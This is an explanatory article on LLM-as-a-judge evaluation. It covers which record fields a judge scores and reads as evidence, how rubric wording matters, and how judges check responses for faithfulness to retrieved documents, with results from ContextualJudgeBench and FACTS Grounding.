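# Judge models that score contexts and gold answers as well as model responses

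## What a judge model reads and what it scores

A judge model is a language model that grades text. It receives text, usually another language model's output, and a question about it, such as whether it is polite or whether it answers what the user asked. It returns a score, a label or a choice between two candidates, often with a few sentences of explanation. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model).

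Developers adopted judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics are a poor guide to coherence. Those metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, even when many different outputs would be acceptable. In the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) add that a language model can adapt its criteria to the task, whereas an older metric measures one fixed thing.

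Many judge models are ordinary general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which describes the model as an expert evaluator, provides the question and the response under labelled headings, and instructs the model to reason step by step before giving a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other judges are fine-tuned, meaning that they are trained further on examples of judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists the methods in use: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good judgments; preference optimisation, where it learns from a good and a bad judgment of the same case; and, more recently, reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts a program can check. Several examples below use GLIDER, a small fine-tuned judge that Deshpande, Ravi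 and colleagues built at the company Patronus AI (*GLIDER*, 2024). They trained it from a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using records in which any part could be the one to score.

A pointwise judge scores one text alone. A pairwise judge sees two and picks the better one, which is the most common setup for fine-tuned judges. A listwise judge ranks a whole list, usually of search results. Li and colleagues warn against treating pointwise and pairwise judgments as interchangeable, because a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but still pick the second when it sees them side by side. A pairwise judge may pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C. Pairwise judges also tend to favor answers in a particular position, so researchers often run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and give credit only when the judge is right both times. This measure is called consistent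 accuracy, and random guessing scores 25% on it.

The criterion is the question the judge must answer, and the rubric describes what earns each score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes these terms from education research, where a rubric is a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance on each. Its distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics also comes from that field. A grader using a holistic rubric makes one overall judgment of, say, an essay's quality, while a grader using an analytic rubric scores parts of that quality, such as fluency and organisation, separately.

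### Four choices that define an evaluation task

The sample prompt above has two blanks, one for the question and one for the response. Real evaluations often include more. For example, a customer-service assistant might look up company policy before it replies. Each case then includes the customer's question, the documents the search returned, and the reply, and a team testing the assistant may have written the right answer in advance. Everything the judge receives about one case is the evaluation record, and each labelled part is a field. The four fields here are the input, the context (the documents), the response, and the gold answer, which many authors call the reference answer.

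A judge model can score text other than the response. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice as the evaluation of "objects, actions, or decisions", which does not limit it to responses. Defining an evaluation task requires four choices: the target field, which is the text to be scored; the evidence fields, which the judge reads in order to score the target; the criterion; and the scale, which may be pass or fail, a number from 1 to 5, or a fixed list of labels.

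Li and colleagues give a similar but coarser formal definition. Their judge takes an evaluation type (pointwise, pairwise or listwise), criteria, an item to evaluate and, optionally, references. They divide evaluations into reference-based and reference-free, and classify checking a text against its source documents as reference-free. A judge that reads only a response is therefore in the same class as one that compares the response with ten pages of policy, although their tasks are very different. Listing the evidence field by field distinguishes them.

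It also makes the possibilities countable. If the record has *n* fields, the designer can choose any one as the target and either show each of the other *n* − 1 fields to the judge or withhold it, which makes *n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> pairings of a target with a set of evidence fields. Two fields allow 4 pairings, three allow 12, and four allow 32. With four fields, the response is the target in 8 pairings, and the judge scores something else in the other 24.

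Many of the 32 pairings are useless. For example, a judge that sees only a gold answer can catch typos but little else. Patronus AI's *Evaluator Reference Guide* gives an idea of which pairings people found worth building, because it lists the fields that each ready-made evaluator on the company's platform required. The last column of the table gives the guide's name for each kind of evaluator, where it had one.

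| Target field | Evidence fields | Question for the judge | Name in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | none | Is the text abusive? Is it polite? Is it valid JSON? | toxicity, is-polite, is-json |
| Response | input | Is the response on topic? | answer-relevance |
| Response | input, context | Does the context support everything the response states? (faithfulness) | hallucination |
| Response | gold answer | Does the response agree with the gold answer? (correctness) | fuzzy-match |
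| Context | input | Are the documents on topic? | context-relevance |
| Context | input, gold answer | Do the documents contain enough to reach the gold answer? (context sufficiency) | context-sufficiency |
| Input | none | Does the user's text contain instructions meant to hijack the system? | prompt-injection |
| Input | context | Could anyone answer this question from these documents? | – |
| Gold answer | input, context | Do the documents bear out the answer key? | – |

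The pairings without a name matter mostly to people who build test sets. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviews 63 articles on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then answers from them. In several of those articles, a language model writes the test questions from a document, and sometimes the answers too. A language model or a human expert then filters the results, checking among other things whether each question fits its document and can be answered from it. These checks examine the input before any system has produced a response.

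Choosing the evidence is easy to get wrong. The same guide describes an evaluator called no-age-bias, which checks whether a response shows bias because of ages that the user mentioned in the input. The guide lists only the response as required, so a caller who supplied nothing else would be asking the judge to check for this bias without the input. The guide also contradicts itself on context sufficiency, requiring the response in its summary table but leaving it out of the detailed entry. The detailed entry looks right, because context sufficiency is defined as whether the documents suffice to reach a known answer, which does not depend on the response.

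Showing the judge every field is not safe, because a field that looks harmless can change what the judge compares the target with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for errors in short answers to factual questions. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Supplying the passage that held the relevant facts lowered the figure to 15%. The question holds no evidence that the answer is wrong, and the researchers suspect that it prompted the judge to form its own belief about the right answer and grade against that. They could not isolate the cause, because the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording.

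### A response that is correct but unfaithful

A test case from Deshpande and colleagues shows how strongly a verdict can depend on the choice of evidence. The context falsely states that George R. R. Martin wrote the Harry Potter series. The question is who wrote the series, and the response is J. K. Rowling. The criterion is whether the response faithfully follows the information in the context. GLIDER failed the response, and its explanation included both the contradiction with the context and the context's error about the author. The verdict is right for this criterion, although it feels odd to fail a true statement.

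The original record had no gold answer. If we add "J. K. Rowling" as the gold answer, the same response is correct because it matches that answer, but unfaithful because the context names Martin. If we then change only the response, to "George R. R. Martin", it becomes faithful, since it repeats what the context states, but incorrect.

When the context is the target, the judge gives another two verdicts. The document is relevant because it is about who wrote Harry Potter, but it is insufficient because it lacks what a reader would need to arrive at "J. K. Rowling". These verdicts don't depend on which author the response names, so a team can use them to examine the search step separately from the model that writes the answers. If the gold answer becomes the target and the context the evidence, the gold answer fails. The fault lies with the document, but the record shows only that the two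 don't match. To identify the cause, a judge would need to use its parametric knowledge, meaning information from its training rather than from the prompt.

Whether correctness or faithfulness matters more depends on the use. In a trivia game, a correct response is good even if it is unfaithful to the context. But if an assistant answers questions about this month's refund policy, a model that ignores the documents it was given and relies on its training data is a liability, even when its answer is correct.

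### Field names and tags

The field names in evaluation software limit what a user can easily ask. Patronus AI had the more explicit scheme. Its *Core Concepts* defines four fields: `evaluated_model_input`, `evaluated_model_output`, `evaluated_model_retrieved_context` and `evaluated_model_gold_answer`, the last being the "correct" or expected answer to the user's input. All four were optional for GLIDER and the company's general judge evaluators, so the user's criterion had to establish which field to score. A later client library, documented in Patronus AI's *Patronus Objects*, shortened the names to `task_input`, `task_output`, `task_context` and `gold_answer`, and added slots for a system prompt and metadata. According to Patronus AI's *Evaluators*, the company has since retired the platform and its evaluation interface.

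MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI applications, divides the record differently, into five reserved variables that users can include in a custom judge's instructions. The basic ones are `inputs`, `outputs` and `expectations`, which holds the gold answer or whatever else the tester wanted to see. The other two are `conversation`, for a whole dialogue, and `trace`, for the record of the steps an application took. MLflow's *Template-based LLM Scorers* warns that any other name, such as `question`, will cause an error, and explains that the restriction keeps behaviour consistent and protects against injected template code. The user also declares in advance whether the judge will return a yes-or-no value, a number, text or one of a fixed set of labels.

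Retrieved documents have no variable of their own in this scheme, so a custom judge that needs them must get them from one of the permitted variables. As a result, a judge's arguments don't always show whether it scores the context. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*, a list of the ready-made judges in the same toolkit, gives the arguments `inputs` and `outputs` for both RetrievalRelevance and Safety. RetrievalRelevance checks whether the retrieved context is relevant to the user's request, and Safety checks whether the content is free of harmful material.

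A judge model receives its input as a single string of text, so prompts commonly wrap each field in a pair of tags to show where the documents end and the response begins. The public description page for Patronus AI's *GLIDER* model recommends a prompt that puts the documents between CONTEXT tags, the user's question between USER INPUT tags, and the response between MODEL OUTPUT tags. The criterion and the rubric follow under their own headings. Users can rename the tags, for example to number the turns of a dialogue, but the criterion must name the exact tags to be judged.

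That condition is more important than its place in the instructions suggests, because nothing else in the prompt distinguishes the text being scored from the evidence. Under the Harry Potter criterion, the judge checks whether the MODEL_OUTPUT follows the CONTEXT. If the criterion were instead whether the CONTEXT is relevant to the USER INPUT, the judge would score the CONTEXT, even with the same tags and data. Databricks' *Create a guidelines LLM judge* gives similar advice for judges that accept fields with arbitrary names. It gives "The response must only use facts present in retrieved_context" as an example of a good criterion and "Be factual" as an example of a bad one.

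### Why vague criteria do more harm as fields multiply

"Be factual" is a tolerable instruction when the judge sees only a response, because it can only mean that the response should agree with the facts as far as the judge knows them. If the record also includes a context, the instruction could mean that the response should agree with the documents, and if there is a gold answer, it could mean that the response should agree with that. On the Harry Potter record, with Rowling as the response, the response fails if it is judged against the documents and passes on the other two readings. A criterion that also leaves out its target is even worse. "There should be no misinformation" could apply to the response or the context, and on that record only the context contains any. This argument rests on counting the possible readings, and no experiment behind it varies vagueness and the number of fields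 together. It needs few assumptions, though, because each new field is one more thing that a loosely worded criterion could refer to.

GLIDER's best-documented failure of this kind involved only one field. Deshpande and colleagues gave it a one-line question in Turkish, tagged as a model's output, about whether a medicine is given to children under 11. The criterion was that the output should contain no misinformation, and the rubric gave 0 for false, inaccurate or misleading information and 1 for correct information grounded in reliable sources. GLIDER treated the question as misinformation, explaining that it "suggests a specific age group" for a treatment without evidence and that the question form shows an uncertainty unsuited to medical information. Neither score fits, because a question is neither false nor grounded in reliable sources. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the result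 to the criterion, which does not cover neutral or irrelevant text, and the model's behaviour to training data whose criteria were always very detailed. They advise running a simple version of the criterion first, looking at the failures and adding instructions for the cases it missed.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task underspecified when a careful rater could find several options reasonable and the scale has no way to express that. The definition fits this case fairly well. If yes and no are both defensible, a rater who must choose one has to apply some rule of their own, and a human and a judge model may apply different rules. They describe adding a "Maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The Turkish line needs a slightly different option, for text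 that makes no claim. Both remedies change the scale, because rewording the criterion would not help a judge that can only choose 0 or 1.

Some vagueness will remain however a criterion is revised. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity, where a phrase has several meanings and the judge has to settle on one, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary is fuzzy. Naming the fields in a criterion removes ambiguity about what to compare with what, but it doesn't determine how loose a paraphrase of the gold answer can be and still count as agreeing with it.

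Researchers have now measured fairly well how judges handle one kind of incomplete instruction, a rubric with several criteria and no rule for conflicts between them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) a list of which response had won on each of five criteria. They told the models to name an overall winner only if that response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and otherwise to report that the case was undetermined. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, all six models handled every clear case correctly. On the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the two responses, 577 of these choices stayed with the same response. All 577 went to the response that had won on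 more criteria, although the prompt expressly forbade deciding that way.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations. In a further test of three models with reasoning switched on, there were 2 in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning does not supply a rule that the rubric lacks. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, judged 400 conflicts in which the rubric left the trade-off open and it had to work from the text of the responses. In 29.8% of them, it picked a winner without stating the assumption it had added. Extra fields make such conflicts more likely. Suppose a pairwise judge has to choose the more accurate and more faithful of two responses, "Rowling" and "Martin" from the record above. Each wins on one count, so the rubric does not determine a winner. A judge that names one has chosen, without guidance from the rubric, whether faithfulness to the documents or factual accuracy matters more.

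Specifying too much usually seems better than specifying too little, but Deshpande and colleagues go too far when they conclude from their failure cases that it always is. Kumar and colleagues offer some support for the weaker claim. They separately varied whether a judge saw the question, the source documents, and a list of stated requirements. For a language-model judge, the documents accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while the requirements did most to reduce false alarms. They worked out this breakdown after their original prediction, which also covered a different kind of judge, had failed. But when the same researchers gave the judge a taxonomy of 25 constraint types in a test on instruction following, it found 7.7 percentage points more of the real failures and its false-alarm rate rose by 19 points.

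Huynh and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Adding representative examples and background to a rubric, and asking about each criterion in a separate call, tended to bring judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. The benefit also depended on the judge. For one essay question, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for the quality of ideas rose from 0.474 to 0.552 when the examples and background were added to the separate calls. Llama-3.1-70B's correlation was 0.552 both before and after.

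Agreement between judges is a poor sign that clarifying a rubric has worked. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score texts, found the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and asked a language model to rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed noticeably more with one another, and Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) rose by 0.069. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard set in advance. The procedure never used human ratings to choose or rewrite clauses, so it could lead judges to interpret a clause the same way without checking whether the experts had interpreted it that way too.

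## Judging a response against the documents it was given

A judge that checks a response against its context has to answer several questions in order, starting with whether the documents contain enough information to answer the user. If they don't, the correct response is a refusal, and any answer fails, however plausible it sounds. A refusal also fails when the documents are sufficient.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where the user asks how many feet the largest lake in New Hampshire sits below Lake Kanasatka. The documents give the lakes' locations and sizes but not their elevations. One response declines to answer because the elevations are missing. The other acknowledges this but supplies "typical" figures of 504 and 510 feet and answers 6. Under a faithfulness criterion, the first response is better, even if 6 feet is correct.

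When the documents contain an answer, the judge breaks the response into claims and looks for support for each one, which can take some inference. In another case, the question is whether Star Wars was a book or a film first, and the document dates the novelization to November 1976 and the film to 1977. These dates imply that the book came first, though the document doesn't state it outright, so "The book was published first" is faithful and "Movie first" is not.

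Coverage and brevity come last, and they matter because a response can be faithful but nearly useless. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, based on its annual report. The report fully supports the response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," but the response gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

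Researchers define faithfulness differently. A prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) counts a response as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it adds outside facts when the task implies that the answer must come from the context. Otherwise the model may add facts, even unverifiable ones. Cheng and colleagues require support for every claim except those that need none. A true but unsupported addition can therefore pass one judge and fail another, even if both apply their definitions correctly.

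### Checking each claim or giving one verdict

RAGAS, a toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks each statement in a response separately. A language model lists the statements, then decides whether the context supports each one. The faithfulness score is the fraction of statements that the context supports.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a system has documents about the 2015 NBA draft. One response correctly reports that the Minnesota Timberwolves won the first pick and that this was their first win through the lottery. It then repeats the second point and adds an unverifiable sentence about the Los Angeles Lakers. If we count that last sentence as one claim, the context supports two of the three distinct claims, for a score of 0.67. But if the judge model lists the repeated claim twice, the score rises to 0.75, so padding a response with supported text makes it look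 more faithful.

MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024, replaces the prompts with a model trained for the purpose. It takes a document and a claim, but not the user's question, and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. *RAGBench* (2024) describes a design that needs even less compute, a small fine-tuned model that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response as supported or not in a single pass.

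A judge can instead read everything and give one verdict. Lynx, a fine-tuned detector from Patronus AI, writes out its reasoning and then passes or fails the whole answer. With the prompt in *Play Favorites*, the judge also gives one overall label, but on a five-step scale from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful".

Checking each claim separately lets a developer see which sentence went wrong, but combining the results into a verdict on the whole response is harder. If a single unsupported claim fails the response, the checker's small errors accumulate. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of one another, will fail 46% of faithful responses that contain 20 claims. If the results are averaged instead, a response with 19 trivial but supported claims and one invented drug dose scores 0.95.

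*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by giving the main conclusion priority. Its judge labels a legal answer "unsupported" if the main conclusion lacks support, and "partially supported" if only secondary claims do. A judge that gives a single verdict can apply this rule directly, but one that counts claims would need to weight them.

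One small direct comparison comes from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), whose author labelled 20 responses by hand according to whether each contained at least one unsupported or added claim. The study's own judge agreed with 19 of the labels, and RAGAS agreed with 15 when any score below 1 counted as flagging the response. This is weak evidence against claim counting, because the study's judge had the advantage of using the study's own rubric and, with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large at least one time in eight.

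Changing the model behind the judge also changed the results. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in a Llama model's answers. A difference between Haiku and the Llama model that had barely counted as reliable then disappeared.

### How Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench

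Xu and colleagues at Salesforce released the main test of these skills, ContextualJudgeBench, in March 2025. It contains 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a question or instruction and a context, and the judge must pick the better response. When each response is better on a different criterion, a fixed order of criteria decides the winner. Refusal comes first. If only one response declines to answer, the winner depends on whether the context contains an answer. If both answer, the more faithful one wins. Completeness decides between equally faithful responses, and conciseness between equally complete ones.

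The pairs fall into eight splits of about 250 each. Some come from existing datasets in which human annotators rated several responses to the same context. For others, a language model wrote a flawed response or made a good one worse.

| Criterion | Kind of case | Pairs | Mean context length (tokens) | Where the worse response came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answerable question | 250 | 1,444 | A model wrote a refusal, claiming that information was missing |
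| Refusal | Unanswerable question | 250 | 418 | A model had to give a specific answer |
| Faithfulness | Question answering | 250 | 414 | Annotators had found errors, or a model wrote an unfaithful answer |
| Faithfulness | Summary | 250 | 1,754 | Annotators had rated it less faithful |
| Completeness | Question answering | 250 | 658 | Annotators had found gaps, or a model cut some details and padded others |
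| Completeness | Summary | 251 | 1,066 | Annotators had rated it less complete |
| Conciseness | Question answering | 255 | 1,086 | Annotators had found irrelevant or repeated text, or a model inserted quotations |
| Conciseness | Summary | 244 | 1,557 | Annotators had rated it less concise |

The prompt for writing unfaithful answers allowed them to be correct, as long as they were unfaithful to the context, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge can prefer the wrong response in these pairs. In the refusal and faithfulness splits, the two responses are about equally long, so length is a weak clue to which is better. In the conciseness pairs for question answering, the worse response averages 281 tokens and the better one 116.

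To check whether the order of criteria is reasonable, Xu and colleagues compared it with 411 pairs of summaries that people had scored overall and on each criterion. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89%, and had less irrelevant information in 74%. These percentages match the order, but the 94% includes 301 pairs in which the two summaries were equally factual. In the remaining 110, people chose the less factual summary a little over a fifth of the time. So the order describes average human priorities fairly well, but the annotators didn't always follow the rule that faithfulness outranks completeness. Franzone and colleagues use a slightly different order for legal answers. They put correctness after faithfulness, because an answer can rest on the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion, and they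 drop conciseness as too subjective.

### Scores, and how a judge can do worse than guessing

Xu and colleagues tested 11 fine-tuned judges and 9 general-purpose models. The table shows consistent accuracy for some of them, which is the percentage of pairs the judge got right in both orders. It also includes RAGAS and MiniCheck, which the researchers ran as reference points.

| Split | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | SFRJudge-8B | GLIDER | RAGAS | MiniCheck-7B |
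|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 12.0 | 62.4 | 93.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4 | 34.4 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 22.0 | 8.8 | 60.0 | 20.4 |
| Faithful, QA | 84.4 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| Faithful, summary | 59.2 | 58.0 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 38.8 | 9.2 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
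| Complete, QA | 48.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 | – |
| Complete, summary | 63.7 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 28.7 | 23.1 | – |
| Concise, QA | 15.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 5.1 | – | – |
| Concise, summary | 27.0 | 35.7 | 26.2 | 36.1 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.1 | 4.1 | – | – |
| Average | 55.3 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 16.8 | – | – |

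OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest, with 55.3. The best fine-tuned judge, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4 and came from the same laboratory as the benchmark. The much smaller GLIDER scored 16.8, well below the 25 expected from guessing.

Coin flips pick the right response in both orders on about 25% of pairs. A judge that often decides by position can score lower, even if it doesn't prefer bad responses. If it always picks the first response, it is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair, so its consistent accuracy is 0. If it decides by position on a share *f* of the pairs and is right in both orders on a share *a* of the rest, it scores (1 − *f*) × *a*, which is 18% when *f* is 70% and *a* is 60%.

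A bias towards some feature of the text, such as length, can have the same effect. On the conciseness pairs for question answering, a judge that prefers longer responses will usually pick the wrong one in both orders, and even o1 scored only 15.3. GLIDER's average combines very different scores. It scored 45.6 on faithfulness in question answering, the same as GPT-4o-mini and above SFRJudge-8B, but only 9.2 on faithfulness in summaries, where the contexts are about four times as long.

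### Refusals

The two refusal splits have to be read together, because a judge with a fixed preference does well on one and badly on the other. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 93.6 on unanswerable questions and 0.0 on answerable ones when Xu and colleagues told it to prioritise refusal validity. It was picking refusals whether or not the question could be answered.

Most judges lean the other way, towards a substantive answer. SFRJudge-70B scored 87.6 when the answer deserved to win and 32.4 when the refusal did. Its base model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 59.6 and 48.0, so fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising a justified refusal. SFRJudge-8B differs from its own base model in the same way. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because judge training data is built on the assumption that every response tries to do what the user asked, and seldom includes a refusal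 that deserves to win. But o1 and o3-mini also did much worse on unanswerable questions, and they were not trained as specialised judges, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

MiniCheck has the widest gap between faithfulness and refusals. It scored 83.2 on faithfulness in question answering, nearly as high as o1, but 20.4 on unanswerable questions. Because MiniCheck scores each response alone, swapping the order of the responses changes nothing, and random scores would earn about 50 rather than 25. Its 20.4 is therefore well below chance, and its 83.2 is better compared with the 90.0 that o1 reached in the better of its two orders. On summaries, MiniCheck's 70.4 beats even o1's better-order score of 66.8.

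The design of MiniCheck probably explains its failure on refusals. A refusal mostly states what the documents leave out, and a classifier that looks for supporting passages finds few for a claim that something is missing. The competing answer may contain several facts from the documents, followed by an invented one. MiniCheck also doesn't receive the question, so it can't identify the invented fact as the one the user wanted. This makes it a good component for checking claims after a separate step has established that the question is answerable.

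*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests refusals without requiring the judge to decide whether the documents suffice. The system being tested receives either sufficient or insufficient contexts, with instructions to answer only from them and otherwise to admit that it doesn't know. The judge reads the question, the gold answer and the response, and labels the response as an abstention, correct or wrong. It never sees the documents, because whoever built the contexts has already determined whether they suffice. As a result, an answer recalled from training gets the same label as one taken from the documents, and the two can be distinguished only by comparing results across the two kinds of context.

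### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the right response for a reason unrelated to the criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges wrote for their correct verdicts and decide whether each verdict rested on the intended criterion. When only verdicts that did were counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges mostly used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but mostly did not for completeness and conciseness. The check depends on GPT-4o interpreting the explanations correctly, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

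In a separate test, the researchers dropped the four-step order and gave each judge only the criterion that applied to the pair. The average for o1 rose from 55.3 to 63.1. Nearly all of the gain came from conciseness, where its score on question answering rose from 15.3 to 64.3. Its faithfulness scores rose by 2 points at most. On the same conciseness split, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 15.7 to 90.6. These models could evidently recognise the shorter of two adequate answers but did not reach that step when they had to work through the others first. A developer who knows which criterion matters should therefore state only that one, though this will help little if the judge is weak at checking facts.

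### Length, juries and repeated sampling

Longer contexts made the judges less accurate, and longer responses reduced accuracy more. Averaged over six strong judges, consistent accuracy on contexts of more than about 1,000 tokens was 64% for the shortest responses and 21% for the longest. With the shortest contexts, it was 58% for the longest responses. Length probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because the pairs with the longest responses include many pairs judged on conciseness, on which the judges failed for other reasons. Xu and colleagues do not report the combined effect of both lengths within a single criterion. The contexts are also short by current standards, averaging 1,048 tokens with a maximum of roughly 10,000.

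Spending more computation on each verdict helped little. A jury of three judges deciding by majority vote rarely beat its strongest member, whether the judges were small or large. The judges agreed too little for their votes to reinforce one another, with Krippendorff's alpha barely passing 0.2 on the best split. Taking the majority of ten verdicts from the same judge also changed little, and so did prompting the judge to rule on the faithfulness of each response before comparing them.

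More elaborate methods gave GPT-4o a modest gain. Its average rose from 45.8 to 51.4 when it first wrote a rubric for each case. The same method lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 38.8 to 37.4, perhaps because a weaker model writes weaker rubrics.

Consistency may be more useful during training. *Judge as A Judge* (2025) describes a judge trained on the consistency of its own verdicts, which then supplies the reward for training a system that answers from documents. Systems trained this way answered better than those trained with ordinary judges or a word-matching metric, even when that metric was used to score the final answers. These results show that the judge is useful for training, but it could still get many individual cases wrong.

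Reward models return a score without an explanation. They also take no instructions, which is a further handicap here because a developer cannot tell them the order of the criteria. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tested 45 reward models on responses written from retrieved documents, and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model averaged 74.5. On ContextualJudgeBench, where guessing gives 50, Xu and colleagues measured a plain accuracy of 59.3 for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model.

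### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Unlike ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges, Google's FACTS Grounding uses judges to test other models, so judging errors directly affect a public leaderboard. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judges each give a single verdict on the whole response, and fail it if any claim that needs support lacks it. The score is the average of their pass rates. The same judges also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, such as the one about challenges in Q3, and these count as failures.

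For the second version, in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the judges. They compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. We can work out from the published precision and recall that 252 of these responses were grounded in the document and 68 were not, and how many of each kind a judge got wrong.

| Judge | Version of the prompt | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Macro-F1 |
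|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 10 | 3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | old | 20 | 29 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 19 | 54 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 33 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | new | 46 | 69 | 65.2 |

The first three models were the judges in the original version, and the last two replaced them. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses, which is sensible when one kind is rare. The new judges have accuracies of 76% and 72%, lower than the 79% that a judge would get by passing everything. They are still more useful than that, because a judge that passes everything finds no ungrounded responses. But most of the responses they fail are ones the human raters considered fine.

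Changing the judges had a large effect on the leaderboard. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published results, lists 87.8 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models score 74.2 and 69.9 under the new judges. The prompts are the same, so stricter judging is the most likely cause, although the model versions may differ slightly. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark should not appear in the same ranking.

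In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on grounding with 74.2, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are also the two judges, so they grade their own answers as well as the other models'. The researchers use judges from different companies to limit the resulting bias, but that doesn't remove it.

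The scores also have a ceiling below 100. If the new judges made errors at the same rate on the leaderboard as in the comparison with human raters, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78, and the leader would already be close to that. The assumption can't hold exactly, because a model that never gave a grounded response would then still score about 42, and o3 scored 36.2. Either the error rates differ between systems or the judges disqualified many of o3's responses for not addressing the request. A gap of a few points near the top is weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

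### Where faithfulness judges stand now

Every model in the ContextualJudgeBench table dates from early 2025 or before, so o1's 55.3 doesn't show what today's best models can do. General judging ability has improved a lot since then. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 reached a consistent accuracy of 84.9 on JudgeBench, a hard test of pairwise judging that supplies no documents. It is less certain how much of this improvement carries over to judging faithfulness. The small judge Atla Selene scored 21.1 on JudgeBench and 37.1 on ContextualJudgeBench, so a score on one test is at best a rough guide to a score on the other.

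Training reward models on data specific to this task has improved their judgments. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) used only 4,000 preference pairs to train models of 7 to 24 billion parameters to judge responses written from retrieved documents. These models scored 15.5 percentage points higher on ContextualJudgeBench than reward models of more than 70 billion parameters, some of which had been trained on as many as 2.4 million general-purpose examples.

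Without such training, small models remain poor at this. In September 2026 Franzone and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on 373 of the ContextualJudgeBench pairs, and most were barely above chance. Their figures are not comparable with o1's, because they did not prompt the models to judge. They scored each response by the probability the model assigned to it, and guessing earns 50% on that measure. The score is a sum of log-probabilities that falls with every token, so longer responses tend to lose, which reverses the usual length bias. Most of the models did better on conciseness than on completeness or refusals. Training on contextual pairs helped, most of all with refusals.

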